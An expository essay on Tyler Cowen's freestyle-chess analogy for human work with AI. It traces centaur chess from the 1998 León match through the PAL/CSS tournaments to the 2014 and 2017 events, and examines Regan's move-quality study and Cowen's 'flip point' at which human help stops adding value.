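# Tyler Cowen's freestyle chess analogy for work with AI

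## Chess played by people with computers, 1998 to 2008

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including computers, books, databases and other people. It began with an exhibition match in Spain in 1998 and grew into a series of online tournaments between 2005 and 2008. For some years, people working with chess programs beat programs playing alone. In his book *Average Is Over* (2013) and on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen took these teams as a model of future work with intelligent machines.

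### Engines, clocks and ratings

A chess engine chooses its moves by search. It generates the possible moves in a position, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on to a certain depth, which programmers count in plies (one ply is one move by one side). It scores the position at the end of each line, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces, with corrections for things like an exposed king. Then it works backwards to find the move with the best outcome against good replies. Engines from around the year 2000 hardly ever made mistakes in short runs of captures and threats.

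Events beyond a chess engine's search depth have no effect on its choice of move, so an engine could choose a move that led to a loss which only showed up a few moves later. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The same limit made engines poor at slow plans whose benefit came twenty moves later.

Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the freestyle tournaments and reported on them, described a clear case of a centaur beating an engine in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). A centaur is a human or group of humans playing together with engines. The engine ran on 32 processors, was entered as Mission Control, and had Black. At move 24 White made a quiet bishop move that worked only because White could give up a rook for a knight six moves later and then force mate. The engine's search did not reach that sacrifice until two or three moves after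 the bishop move, when Black had no defence left, and Mission Control resigned.

An opening book is a stored collection of prepared first moves, which an engine plays without calculating. In this game, White chose a rare 21st move that was not in Mission Control's book, and the engine kept playing fast in a position that called for long calculation.

The time control matters because people need time to compare moves from several engines. A time control of "60m+15s" gives each player 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, or 75 minutes in a 60-move game.

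Players compare strength by Elo rating. If one side's rating is higher by *d* points, its expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64 per game, which is 64 points from 100 games. Inverting the formula converts a score into an Elo difference.

### León, 1998

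Garry Kasparov, then world champion, narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996. IBM doubled the machine's processing power, and Kasparov lost the 1997 rematch to a computer that examined 200 million positions a second. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) writes that he had noticed computers were good at what people were bad at, and vice versa, and wondered what would happen if they played as partners. In the resulting game, which he called advanced chess, each of the two players could consult a computer during play.

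In June 1998, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both men using computers. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov said the engine had removed tactical blunders for both players: "My advantage in calculating tactics had been nullified by the machine." He added that access to databases of millions of recorded games eased the strain on memory in the opening. The databases can have had only a limited effect, since according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, the players had agreed to consult them in just two of the six games.

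Two articles in The Independent, a London newspaper, criticized the León match. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, counted it among the weekend's "rather pointless matches". Six days later Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, called it "an utterly futile exercise" and suggested that a world champion who needs a computer to think should consider giving up. He thought the only decent chess came in the five-minute play-off, when neither man had time to use a laptop. Kasparov won that game, which followed the first game of the match for 21 moves. Topalov had won the first game with computer help.

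Six games are weak evidence for any rule about how shared computers affect the gap between players. In the next year's match at León, by contrast, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 on identical hardware. Speelman (1999), in *Chess*, attributed the margin partly to playing strength and partly to Anand's ease with computers, since Karpov reportedly preferred to study games from a printout. Access to the same machine could therefore narrow the gap between players or leave it wide, depending on how well each player could use it. By 2003 the León organisers had stopped using computers, as ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003) noted.

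### The first freestyle tournament

Advanced chess kept the two sides equal by giving them the same hardware and allowing no human helpers. Freestyle chess dropped both conditions. A player could bring several engines, a supercomputer or a grandmaster friend, or could enter an engine to play by itself (a "pure engine"). ChessBase, a German company that sells chess software, hosted eight freestyle tournaments on its Playchess server between 2005 and 2008. They were called the PAL/CSS tournaments after the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which paid for the prizes, and the German magazine Computerschach & Spiele.

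The first tournament began in May 2005 with a qualifier for 48 entrants from twenty countries. Eleven advanced to the eight-round main event, where grandmasters and the leading computer teams joined. Each player had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. The favourites were two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer that PAL was developing, but neither reached the quarter-finals. The 16-processor version played without any human involvement and scored 3.5 out of 8. The 32-processor version scored 4, but in an interview in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the Hydra team said that people had intervened in its games and that its software was two days old and not fully tested. Only the 16-processor version's result is therefore clear evidence of a supercomputer failing without human involvement.

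Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Another was Dieb Fritz, an engine playing without a human on a four-processor server, which lost to Vladimir Kosyrev, a Russian grandmaster with a less powerful machine. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) annotates one of their games, in which the engine's pawn push at move 17 fixed two of its pawns on squares of the same colour as its bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until, at move 40, that hemmed-in bishop was the engine's only piece besides the king, and he won seven moves later. The consequence of the mistake came about 46 half-moves after it, far beyond what an engine of the day could search. With four players still in the event, ChessBase concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

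Four days later the eighth quarter-finalist, ZackS, won the tournament. ZackS had won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, each by a full point, and spectators suspected that Kasparov was playing under that name. In the final ZackS beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had the help of computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) then identified ZackS as two amateurs from New Hampshire.

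### How ZackS played

The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They gave their American ratings as 1685 and 1381 (ChessBase's first report had 1398 for Stephen). Some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player with that deficit would be expected to score three points in a thousand games.

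Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary PCs, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and none with more than 512 megabytes of memory. They relied on two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and occasionally consulted two others. For each turn they shortlisted moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on what the engines agreed on. Stephen then analysed some lines and Cramton others, and when either found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They listed among their strengths opening preparation, knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and an ability to get past the horizon effect.

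Stephen, a 24-year-old statistician, had also played more than 10,000 games with engines on Playchess before the tournament. His rating measured how well he played alone at a board and did not include this practice.

The third game of the final is an example of the method. After two draws, the first of which Dobrov had come out of the opening well in, ZackS switched to a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their preparation included a pawn advance at move 16, which they had found in a correspondence game. Opening books rated the position before the advance as fine for Black. By move 16, ZackS had more time on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left.

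At move 23 nearly every engine ranked h3 first, a one-square advance of the pawn in front of White's king. After some thought, ZackS instead played Qe3, moving the queen to the centre. They reasoned that Dobrov's only sensible plan as Black was to push his centre pawns, and that with White's queen on e3 he would first have to move his own queen to a worse square. Dobrov moved his queen to c7, and ZackS played h3 on the next turn. A few moves later Fritz 8 still rated Black's position as slightly better. By move 34, Stephen wrote, almost any engine would show a forced win for White, and Dobrov resigned at move 58.

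Nobody has shown that h3 at move 23 would have been worse, and the notes are the winners' own. But although they often took the engines' advice, here they overruled it for a reason that the evaluation scores didn't reflect. That rules out a common retelling in which two weak players won by simply playing the engine's move. The winners also made mistakes. Against the International Master Jörg Blauert, they chose a bad bishop move that left them, by their own account, probably lost, and in the next game they argued over a promising position and lost their advantage.

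### Kasparov's formula and the later tournaments

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a general lesson from this tournament that has since become much better known than the tournament itself. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had outperformed a strong computer playing by itself. He found it more surprising that the same combination had also outperformed a strong human who had a machine but a worse process.

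The first half of Kasparov's claim fits the 2005 results well enough, since ZackS finished far above Hydra. The second half is harder to support from one event. Nobody measured the quality of any team's process, and Kasparov inferred that the grandmasters' process was inferior from their defeat. The final came down to one win and three draws. By the Elo formula, a score of 2.5 out of 4 corresponds to a rating lead of about 89 points, and if that single win had been a loss, Dobrov would have had the same lead. The earlier rounds make luck a poor explanation for ZackS's whole run, but the presence of six titled players in the last eight suggests that chess strength helped most teams, whatever their process.

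ZackS did not repeat the win. They came seventh of ten in the final of the fifth tournament (Nickel, *Freestyle Chess*, 2007) and 54th of 112 in the main event of the sixth (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). On the July 2007 freestyle rating list, based on 2,445 games, ZackS ranked 33rd with a rating of 2616. The team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, was rated 2740, which gives it an expected score of about 67% against ZackS.

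The later winners are better evidence for Kasparov's view. Nickel's *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (2006) and Hernandez's *Chess Festival in Benidorm* (2007) add to the list of champions.

| Tournament | Champion | Who they were | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1381 | ChessBase |
| 2nd, 2006 | Zor_Champ | A team built around Hydra | Nickel |
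| 3rd, 2006 | Rajlich | Rybka's author, with a grandmaster and an International Master | Nickel |
| 4th, 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek (rated 2276, strong at correspondence chess) and Roman Chytilek | Nickel |
| 5th, 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a mathematician rated 2163 | Nickel |
| 6th, 2007 | Rajlich | Rybka's author and his wife, both International Masters | Nickel |
| 7th, 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams and teammates, none with a chess rating | Hernandez |

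Only one of these teams is known to have included a grandmaster. Williams is a stronger example than ZackS because he did well over four events, with 23 wins, 27 draws and one loss, or 72% of the points. Hernandez, who published these figures, was his teammate. Nielsen explained that such players knew what a centaur has to learn: which lines an engine neglects and which positions it misjudges. He doubted that adding a second or third engine would help much after that. Grandmasters who arrived without this knowledge did badly, and in the sixth tournament none of them qualified for the final.

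The record is mixed on how much the humans added to the engines. The second tournament used a faster time control, with 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move in the final, according to the game database entry *Zor Champ (Computer)*. Four of its eight finalists were pure engines, according to ChessBase's *Freestyle tournament* (2006). For the third tournament, the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move to give the humans more chance to analyse, and no pure engine reached the final.

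By June 2007, engines playing alone could succeed even at the slower time control. Mission Control, which ran Rybka without a human choosing the moves, won the main event of the sixth tournament with five wins and three draws. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play alone, as did five of the ten qualifiers. Pure engines therefore qualified at about the same rate as other entrants, so this event shows no sign of a centaur edge, the margin by which centaurs outscore pure engines.

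Mission Control came only sixth in the final three weeks later. Centaurs filled the top four places, and Nickel credited them with better-prepared openings and sharper attacks. One of those four, though, was Klosterfrau, the entry of the International Master Dennis Breder, who tied for second despite intervening in only two of his nine games. Nickel pointed to Breder's strong opening book and to an opponent's surprising loss on time in a drawish position. Earlier finals also had purely human accidents, such as a mouse slip in the third that turned an equal position into a lost one.

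Draws made any edge harder to detect. They made up 54% of games in the second final, 75% in the third, and 62% in the sixth. In the main event of the eighth tournament, in April 2008, ChessBase counted 55% draws, compared with about 50% in earlier main events at the same time control. The share of games that ended within 30 moves, most of them draws, had doubled to 20%.

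## Cowen's argument in 2013: chess teams as a model of work

Cowen, a professor at George Mason University and a chess champion in his youth, published *Average Is Over* in September 2013, five years after the last PAL/CSS tournament. Most of the book is about American wages. In the opening chapter, reprinted on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, Cowen predicted that workers would increasingly fall into two groups. People whose skills complement the computer could expect good wages, because better machines make their work more valuable, while people who compete with the computer could not.

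Cowen based much of his idea of a complementary skill on chess. The second part of the book, "What Games Are Teaching Us", includes a chapter on freestyle chess called "Our Freestyle Future".

### What made a good team member

Cowen started from the claim that a person and a chess engine together played better than either alone. He discussed it with Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, in *Tyler Cowen on Inequality, the Future, and Average is Over* (2013). Farnam Street's *Average Is Over* reprints part of the conversation, in which Cowen said that a team would mostly beat a computer "if it's a practiced human". According to Commoncog's *Average is Over*, a summary of Cowen's book, he concluded that a person below a certain level of skill made the machine worse.

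One of Cowen's examples was ZackS, the two amateurs who won the first tournament. In a passage that the blog New Savanna quotes, he wrote that they were the best at "aggregating the inputs from different computers" and also had "some formidable hardware". The winners themselves said they had three ordinary PCs. This mistake weakened his case, because better hardware would have been another explanation for their win.

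Cowen wrote in *Average Is Over* that chess engines in the late 1990s still had large gaps in strategy, so a grandmaster could supply the plan and leave short calculations to the machine. As the engines improved, freestyle chess came to favour players who understood how the programs worked. He dated this later period to about 2004–2007.

Cowen told Roberts that members of the best teams were modest about their own judgement and good at asking questions. They ran two or three engines, checked where the engines disagreed, and analysed those positions further. He said very strong players were too tempted to override the computer.

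In the book he described the same attitude in his own use of Shredder, one of the engines ZackS had used. He called it being "meta-rational", meaning that a player has to judge how good their own judgement is. Cowen thought he should defer to Shredder in most positions. He had the best chance of improving on it in complex strategic positions, in some endgames, when it chose a dubious opening, and when it overvalued material. He could not out-calculate it unless the problem lay beyond its search horizon, and he did not always know when it did.

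The skill must involve more than deferring to the engine, since a person who always accepts its move adds nothing, and ZackS did not always accept it. The tournaments also do not show that grandmasters failed because they were overconfident. Dagh Nielsen's point about knowing an engine's weaknesses could also explain their results, and even a modest grandmaster could lack that knowledge.

### From chess to wages

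Cowen thought other industries would repeat the history of chess programs, and in *Average Is Over* he described four steps. At first the program adds hardly anything, and working with it is mainly an investment in building a better one. Then experts in the field work with the program and fill the gaps in what it can do. As the program improves, workers need to understand it very well but need only minimal expertise in the industry. In the end the program is so strong that it hardly needs a person.

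The 1998 León match fits the stage at which experts fill the gaps, and ZackS fits the stage at which understanding the program matters more than expertise. Other work may not follow the same path. New Savanna objects that most tasks are open-ended, whereas chess has fixed rules and a finite number of possible games.

These steps describe the work but not who gets paid for it. Cowen reasoned that the gains from cheap machine intelligence would go to whatever stayed scarce, which meant good land and natural resources, ideas about what to produce, and labour with unusual skills. Unskilled labour and ordinary savings would earn little because they were plentiful. A worker who could raise the value of a major technology even slightly would probably earn well, since a small percentage of something very valuable is a lot of money.

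Few of these workers would need to be programmers. Commoncog's summary mentions the Predator, a military drone that took about 168 workers, including technicians and video analysts, to keep in the air for 24 hours. Cowen also expected a growing need for marketing, because high earners have limited attention, and for managers who could coordinate and motivate small, productive teams.

He predicted that 10 to 15 percent of Americans would be extremely wealthy, according to The Daily Beast's *Welcome to Tyler Cowen's Future of Genius Machines*. Most of the others would have stagnant or falling wages, along with cheap entertainment and education. EconTalk's listening guide calls this a bi-modal distribution of income, one with two peaks and fewer people in between.

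Cowen saw some benefits in the same trends. The American Interest's review of the book (2013) repeats his example of Armenia, whose chess players once had to move to Moscow to compete at the highest levels. Online chess removed that barrier, and he expected online education to help talented people elsewhere in the same way. He also expected employers and customers to use software to assess workers, much as engines already measured chess players' strengths and weaknesses.

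Another part of the analogy, preparing with an engine before a game, does not depend on teams beating engines. Suppose a player expects a game to follow known moves for twenty turns, has prepared a surprise for the next one, and has studied the possible replies with an engine. For part of the game, the opponent then faces "me plus the computer", as Cowen put it, although no computer is in the room. He compared this to a job candidate who arrives at an interview with profit projections from an intelligent machine. The advantage goes to people who study hard and remember what they learned.

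Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT made a similar claim about freestyle chess in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They wrote that people still had a great deal to offer at the highest levels of the game once they could "race with machines". Cowen had read their book before publication, and in Marginal Revolution's *Chat with James Pethokoukis on Average is Over* (2013) he said that he thought along the same lines, though they wrote more about automation and less about inequality. The blogger Vivek Haldar noticed that Cowen, unlike Brynjolfsson and McAfee, wondered whether the pairing of human and machine was only a transitional phase.

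In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the technology writer Martin Ford cited a remark in Cowen's book by a freestyle insider, who said that the very best players were "genetic freaks". Ford thought this showed that working with machines could not be a general solution for people pushed out of routine jobs. His objection is stronger against optimists who offer human-machine teams as a remedy for unemployment than against Cowen, who expected most workers to be left out.

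### Regan's study of move quality

Cowen turned to Kenneth Regan for evidence that the teams played unusually good chess. Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses engines to measure the quality of chess moves. While writing the book, Cowen saw rankings that Regan had made with the engines Rybka and Houdini. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) updates this work with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, too late for the book.

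The study has 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves. Most are one player's games in one event, and 850 come from the PAL/CSS tournaments. Regan compared those 850 with 849 performances by engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008. Because the two groups were almost the same size, the freestyle teams would take about half of the top places in a ranking if both groups played equally well.

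One of his measures was move-matching, the percentage of moves that were the same as Stockfish's first choice. The other was average error, which depends on how much worse the played move was in Stockfish's judgement:

average error = sum of (value of Stockfish's move − value of the move played) / number of moves.

If Stockfish rated its own choice at +0.50 pawns and the played move at +0.30, the error for that move was 0.20 pawns. Regan also calculated a scaled version that adjusted each error for the overall evaluation of the position, because players make larger raw errors when one side is ahead. He left out positions in which one side was ahead by more than three pawns.

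On move-matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If a coin toss decided each place, teams would take 8 or more of the top 10 about one time in eighteen, but would almost never take 85 of the top 100. On both versions of average error, though, the teams took just under half the places.

Move-matching and average error can rank players differently because move-matching ignores the size of a mistake. For example, a team that matches Stockfish on 70 of 100 moves and loses 0.30 pawns on each of the rest would have an average error of 0.09 pawns per move. An engine that matches on only 60 moves but loses 0.05 pawns on each of the rest would have an average error of 0.02.

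The teams did worse than the engines on average error, which Regan attributed to the long engine matches run by a group called CEGT. Engines had lower average errors in those matches than in other events. They had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move, so some of the difference may reflect the engines' extra thinking time.

Using an engine as the judge limits what either measure can show. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less time than the players had. If a team found a good move that Stockfish needed more time to evaluate correctly, the study counted it as an error. Cowen had made this point in the book, writing that no engine would recognise the teams' best games because their strategies went deeper than a machine could evaluate. Regan replied to the general worry by comparing the method to a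 net, which can show which of two bodies of water has more particles even if most of them slip through.

The scores could also be biased in the teams' favor. Teams often chose moves that several engines agreed on, and another engine is more likely to rank such a move first. That would raise a team's move-matching score even if the team were no stronger. Regan did remove a more obvious bias by replacing Rybka 3, the judge in his 2010 study, with Stockfish. Many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, whereas Stockfish existed during the tournaments only as an ancestor called Glaurung.

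The study is good evidence that freestyle teams played at a very high level, but weaker evidence that they played better than engines. The PAL/CSS games ended in 2008, so they could not show whether a team would still have beaten the engines of 2013.

### The flip point

Doubts about the teams' future predated Cowen's book. In January 2010 the logician Harvey Friedman wrote to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics that he was struck by how much better a human with a computer was than either alone. Timothy Chow replied on 1 February that in chess this was "starting to become a thing of the past" (Chow 2010, *AI in Chess/Kasparov*). He pointed out that the tournament Kasparov had written about took place two years before Rybka won the World Computer Chess Championship. He wrote that humans could contribute less and less, and he expected future gains to come mainly from the engines.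 Chow offered no measurements, but Mission Control's mixed results in 2007 fit his view.

Cowen raised the same possibility in *Average Is Over*. If a program's play was close enough to perfection, he asked, "what room is there for the human partners to add wisdom?" He was more definite that autumn in *A Q&A with Tyler Cowen, author of 'Average is Over'*, where he told James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that teams were "maybe barely" better than computers alone. He thought this would change very soon, if it had not already.

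On 5 November 2013 Cowen explained his reasons in a blog post, *What are humans still good for?*. He listed four ways in which a person could improve on an engine:

- directing the search, by discarding unpromising lines so that the engine spends its time on better ones
- noticing where engines disagree and having them look more closely at those lines
- managing the clock, for instance by making an obvious recapture at once
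- knowing the opposing engine's opening book and preparing a trap, although an engine can partly protect itself by varying its openings at random.

Cowen expected most of these advantages to become harder to exploit as engines improved. The exception was spotting disagreements between engines, which he thought would let people add insight to computer programs for a long time. If two engines give clearly different evaluations of a position, at least one is wrong, however strong both are. A person can therefore see where more analysis might help without playing better chess than either engine.

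Even so, he expected the work to get harder. People would have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement between engines, and would then find it harder to decide which one to trust. Older engines had recognisable weaknesses, such as Deep Blue's trouble with blocked pawns, which had helped players decide.

Even this advantage was open to doubt. Nielsen expected little from extra engines. Ford thought comparing the results of several chess programs was uncomfortably close to what IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, already did when it ran hundreds of search algorithms and ranked the results. If software could make the comparison, the team would not need a person to do it.

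All four kinds of help take time, but an engine can produce a strong move in seconds. Cowen wrote that with too little time, human changes may be no better than noise, and human error can make them harmful. In games of 30 or 60 seconds, human help had already been useless for some time.

For slower games he drew on a discussion at RybkaForum, an online forum for computer chess. Some people there thought that humans no longer helped at 90 minutes per game but still did in correspondence chess, with about a day for each move. Cowen believed that the best teams had been ahead at 90 minutes around 2008, and said that 2013 or 2014 "may be another story". He added that all of this needed more systematic testing.

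Cowen's "flip point" is the moment when even the most talented people stop helping. Economists call what a worker adds to the result the worker's marginal product. In freestyle chess, the human player's marginal product is the team's score minus what the engine would have scored alone under the same conditions. At the flip point, it falls to zero, or below zero if the player's changes do more harm than good.

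Cowen's example from outside chess was a person who trains to help a computer read medical scans. For thirteen years this person adds value by correcting the computer's mistakes, or at least by getting the doctor to take a closer look. Each year it takes more time to improve on the computer, until the person's marginal product is zero. The person may be as skilled as ever, but finding the computer's remaining mistakes now takes longer than the job allows.

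## How the teams' advantage over engines shrank after 2013

In November 2013, Cowen wrote that the value of human help needed more systematic testing. The last large comparison of centaurs with pure engines was then more than five years old. A new one, the Freestyle Battle 2014, ran on the InfinityChess server from 4 February to 11 April 2014, with 30 invited players who each played all the others once. Each player had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, close to the 90 minutes at which Cowen thought the best teams had been ahead in 2008.

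### The Freestyle Battle, 2014

Before each round, players chose whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. Sixteen of the 30 always played as centaurs and nine mostly did, switching to an engine when they had other obligations. Three usually let an engine play, and two always did. The tournament director, Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs and pure engines had met 96 times, with 24 wins for the centaurs, 59 draws and 13 losses:

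centaur score = (24 + 59/2) / 96 = 53.5 / 96 ≈ 55.7%.

That is a lead of about 40 points by the Elo formula. But 96 games is a small sample, and a rough 95% range runs from just below zero to about 84 points, so the result is consistent with either a large edge or none.

Part of the centaurs' lead came from playing White more often than Black (54 games to 42), since moving first is a small advantage. They scored 64.8% with White and 44.0% with Black. Weighting the two colors equally gives 54.4%, a lead of about 31 Elo, with a range from about −9 to 72.

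Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening, and that it almost disappeared when the opening gained them nothing. The win rates fit his view. With White, centaurs won 37% of their games and engines won 21%. With Black, both won less than 10% of their games.

The edge also depended on which engine the centaurs faced.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
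|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

The centaurs gained no advantage over Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful computers, but they scored 58% against the other three engines combined. A centaur could still outplay a popular engine on an ordinary computer, but perhaps not a strong engine on much better hardware. The groups are small, and the players chose their own hardware and opening books, so the table cannot separate the effect of human help from that of equipment.

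Nickel attributed the centaurs' wins partly to comparing engines and using knowledge of the opposing engine, two reasons Cowen had also given. Comparing engines had been less useful between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka dominated the others. Nickel added that centaurs chose better long-term plans, often from the opening. Some also had several computers or a team of helpers, although coordinating the helpers took time.

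Engines playing alone used their time efficiently. An engine that played 20 moves instantly from its opening book gained five minutes from the 15 seconds added per move, and it could use all of its opponent's thinking time to prepare a reply. Nickel added that an uninterrupted search sometimes found a key move that centaurs had underestimated or overlooked.

A round 9 game between two centaurs shows what a person could add to the engines, and how easily they could miss the chance. At move 34 Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check. The win depended on a rook sacrifice that paid off only about ten moves later, and several engines rated the check roughly a draw. Günes trusted them, played a rook move instead after three and a half minutes, and reached an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, had meanwhile seen Komodo point to the check.

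In later tests on a four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check and Houdini took 80. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish took about half a minute to rate the sacrifice as probably winning. A person who suspected that the attack was worth examining could have saved most of the engine's search time.

Intagrand, the team of Anson Williams, who had also won the seventh PAL/CSS tournament, won the tournament with 20.5 points, one more than the runner-up. This score comes from the table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). The article's text gives 29 points, but that is the number of games. The win is weak evidence of centaurs' advantage over engines, because most of Intagrand's opponents were centaurs too.

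Human error also affected the standings. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed five games in which a blunder or a fault clearly changed the result. Two were mouse slips, one was a wrongly entered move, one was an engine bug, and in the last a player lost a drawn endgame. Molina, who played in the event, calculated that without such accidents the top two would have been only 20 to 30 Elo points ahead of the third player.

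### Kasparov's bet

On 29 April 2017 Cowen interviewed Kasparov about his new book, *Deep Thinking*. Cowen asked whether a human with a set of programs was still better than the single strongest program, and Kasparov replied, "There's no doubt about it" (Cowen, 2017, *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*).

Cowen pressed Kasparov on whether Rybka Cluster, a version of Rybka that ran on many linked computers, would really lose many games to an operator who collected suggestions from several engines and looked deeper at some lines. Kasparov thought it would, depending on the operator. Cowen suggested that the best operator might be Kasparov or Anson Williams. Kasparov ruled himself out, saying he was a very good chess player but not a very good operator, and repeated his formula about the weak human with a better process. He said he "would probably bet on the human plus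 machine" if a good operator were running two or three machines.

He cited no recent games, and his formula came from the 2005 tournament. Rybka was an easy opponent to choose in 2017. Nickel had described it as out of fashion in 2014, so beating Rybka Cluster would not have shown that a team could beat the best engine of the day.

### The Ultimate Challenge, 2017

The two men spoke during the second week of the Ultimate Challenge, an InfinityChess tournament relevant to Cowen's question. It ran from 21 April to 20 May, had $20,000 in prizes, and was open to both centaurs and pure engines. The most detailed account is by Molina, who played in the tournament and wrote about it on the computer chess forum TalkChess under the name Ozymandias.

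An entry called Zor finished first, beating Soloman on a tie-break after they scored the same number of points. The best-placed centaur, Thomas_A_Anderson, came third. In Ozymandias's thread *$20,000 ICUC*, Anderson complained that he was third only because of the tie-break. The tie-break depended on the scores of a player's opponents, and his first opponent had quit straight after their game.

Zor was very probably a pure engine. The organisers' database marked centaur games with "[ct]", and none of Zor's games had the mark in the tables that Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, compiled during the event. When he checked the original files, he found that five centaur games lacked the mark and three engine games had it, but none of the eight was Zor's. Ozymandias later wrote that, the day after he pointed out the errors, Nickel removed all the marks from the database instead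 of correcting them or debating the corrections. Another participant, Jef Kaan, also counted the "mysterious" Zor among the engines.

Zor led the table after 20 rounds with only three wins, 17 draws and no losses. Anderson had two wins and 18 draws. Ozymandias had adjusted some of the results in the table for blunders and disconnections. Zor's performance rating was 2600 and Anderson's was 2589, a gap that gives Zor an expected score of less than 52% against Anderson. Ozymandias had earlier attributed Zor's lead to lucky pairings. Two of Zor's opponents were more than 200 points weaker, and one of them repeated, up to move 26, an opening line that someone else had lost with four rounds earlier.

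He put the draw rate at 89% partway through the tournament. Thomas Zipproth, who built an opening book called Cerebellum, explained that about a year and a half earlier he had noticed that analysis could now rescue even notoriously difficult openings for Black (Ozymandias, *$20,000 ICUC*). The main exceptions were very closed positions, some endgames that engines misjudged, and fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that a stronger side cannot break. He wrote that most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from errors in an opening book or from games against the few weak entrants. With so many draws, a mouse slip or a lost connection could matter more than the quality of play.

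According to Ozymandias, engines playing without human help also drew more than 90% of their games at an InfinityChess event in August 2017, with only 12 minutes per player plus one second per move.

Kaan still saw an advantage in playing as a centaur. He could use his own opening analysis, which he couldn't load in engine mode. He also thought Stockfish had some positional flaws, and at critical moments he consulted other engines and picked an aggressive move that fitted his hunch about an attack. Ozymandias went through what he took to be Kaan's two wins and attributed them mostly to the opponents' poor openings. He agreed that a centaur played better than an engine, but called the gap between the two best-performing centaurs and the best engines "negligible". He wrote that being a centaur had become more a matter of style than of strength.

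Patrik Schoupal, who had come third in the fifth PAL/CSS tournament and was among the best centaurs in this one, went further. "Draw death is already here," he wrote in Ozymandias's thread, adding that people could no longer suggest anything the engines had not already found. He thought he might stop playing. But Anderson still enjoyed Schoupal's games because they contained good moves that were not the engines' first choice. Both men could be right, since such a move can be as good as the engine's choice without being better.

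### What the draws did to the edge

A high draw rate limits how far centaurs can lead engines. If 90% of games are drawn and centaurs win all the rest, they score 55% (45% from draws and 10% from wins), a lead of only 35 Elo. If they win twice as many games as they lose, roughly the ratio in 2014, they score 51.7%, a lead of about 12 Elo. It would take around 340 games between centaurs and engines to distinguish a 12 Elo lead from zero, and the Freestyle Battle had 96 such games in its first 18 rounds.

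The centaurs' advantage over engines shrank towards zero because strong engines with good opening books seldom lost to anyone. Engines did not, however, begin to beat centaurs regularly.

The best evidence suggests that the teams' useful edge over engines ended between the spring of 2014 and the middle of 2017. Zipproth's observation suggests a change around the end of 2015, although he was describing openings, not centaur results. The edge may have disappeared even earlier, since the 2014 results are consistent with no edge. The 2017 limit rests mostly on the judgement of experienced players, because no one published a count of centaur results against engines for that year like Nickel's for 2014.

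Large tournaments stopped at about the same time, so there was little chance to settle the matter. The Ultimate Challenge appears to have been the last big freestyle event with prize money. Ozymandias described freestyle chess as a hobby for a few hundred people worldwide, and an administrator of InfinityChess now lists the site as suspended. In the 2017 discussion, players proposed fixed openings to produce more wins, but most soon left the conversation.

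### Neural networks and stronger engines

The next major advance in chess engines came too late to explain these results. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind published its work on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Most earlier engines evaluated positions using rules written by programmers, but AlphaZero knew only the rules of chess and started with random moves. Its neural network, a program whose internal numbers are adjusted by training, learned to estimate who would win from a position and to pick which moves to search first. Within 24 hours it played at a superhuman level and convincingly beat Stockfish.

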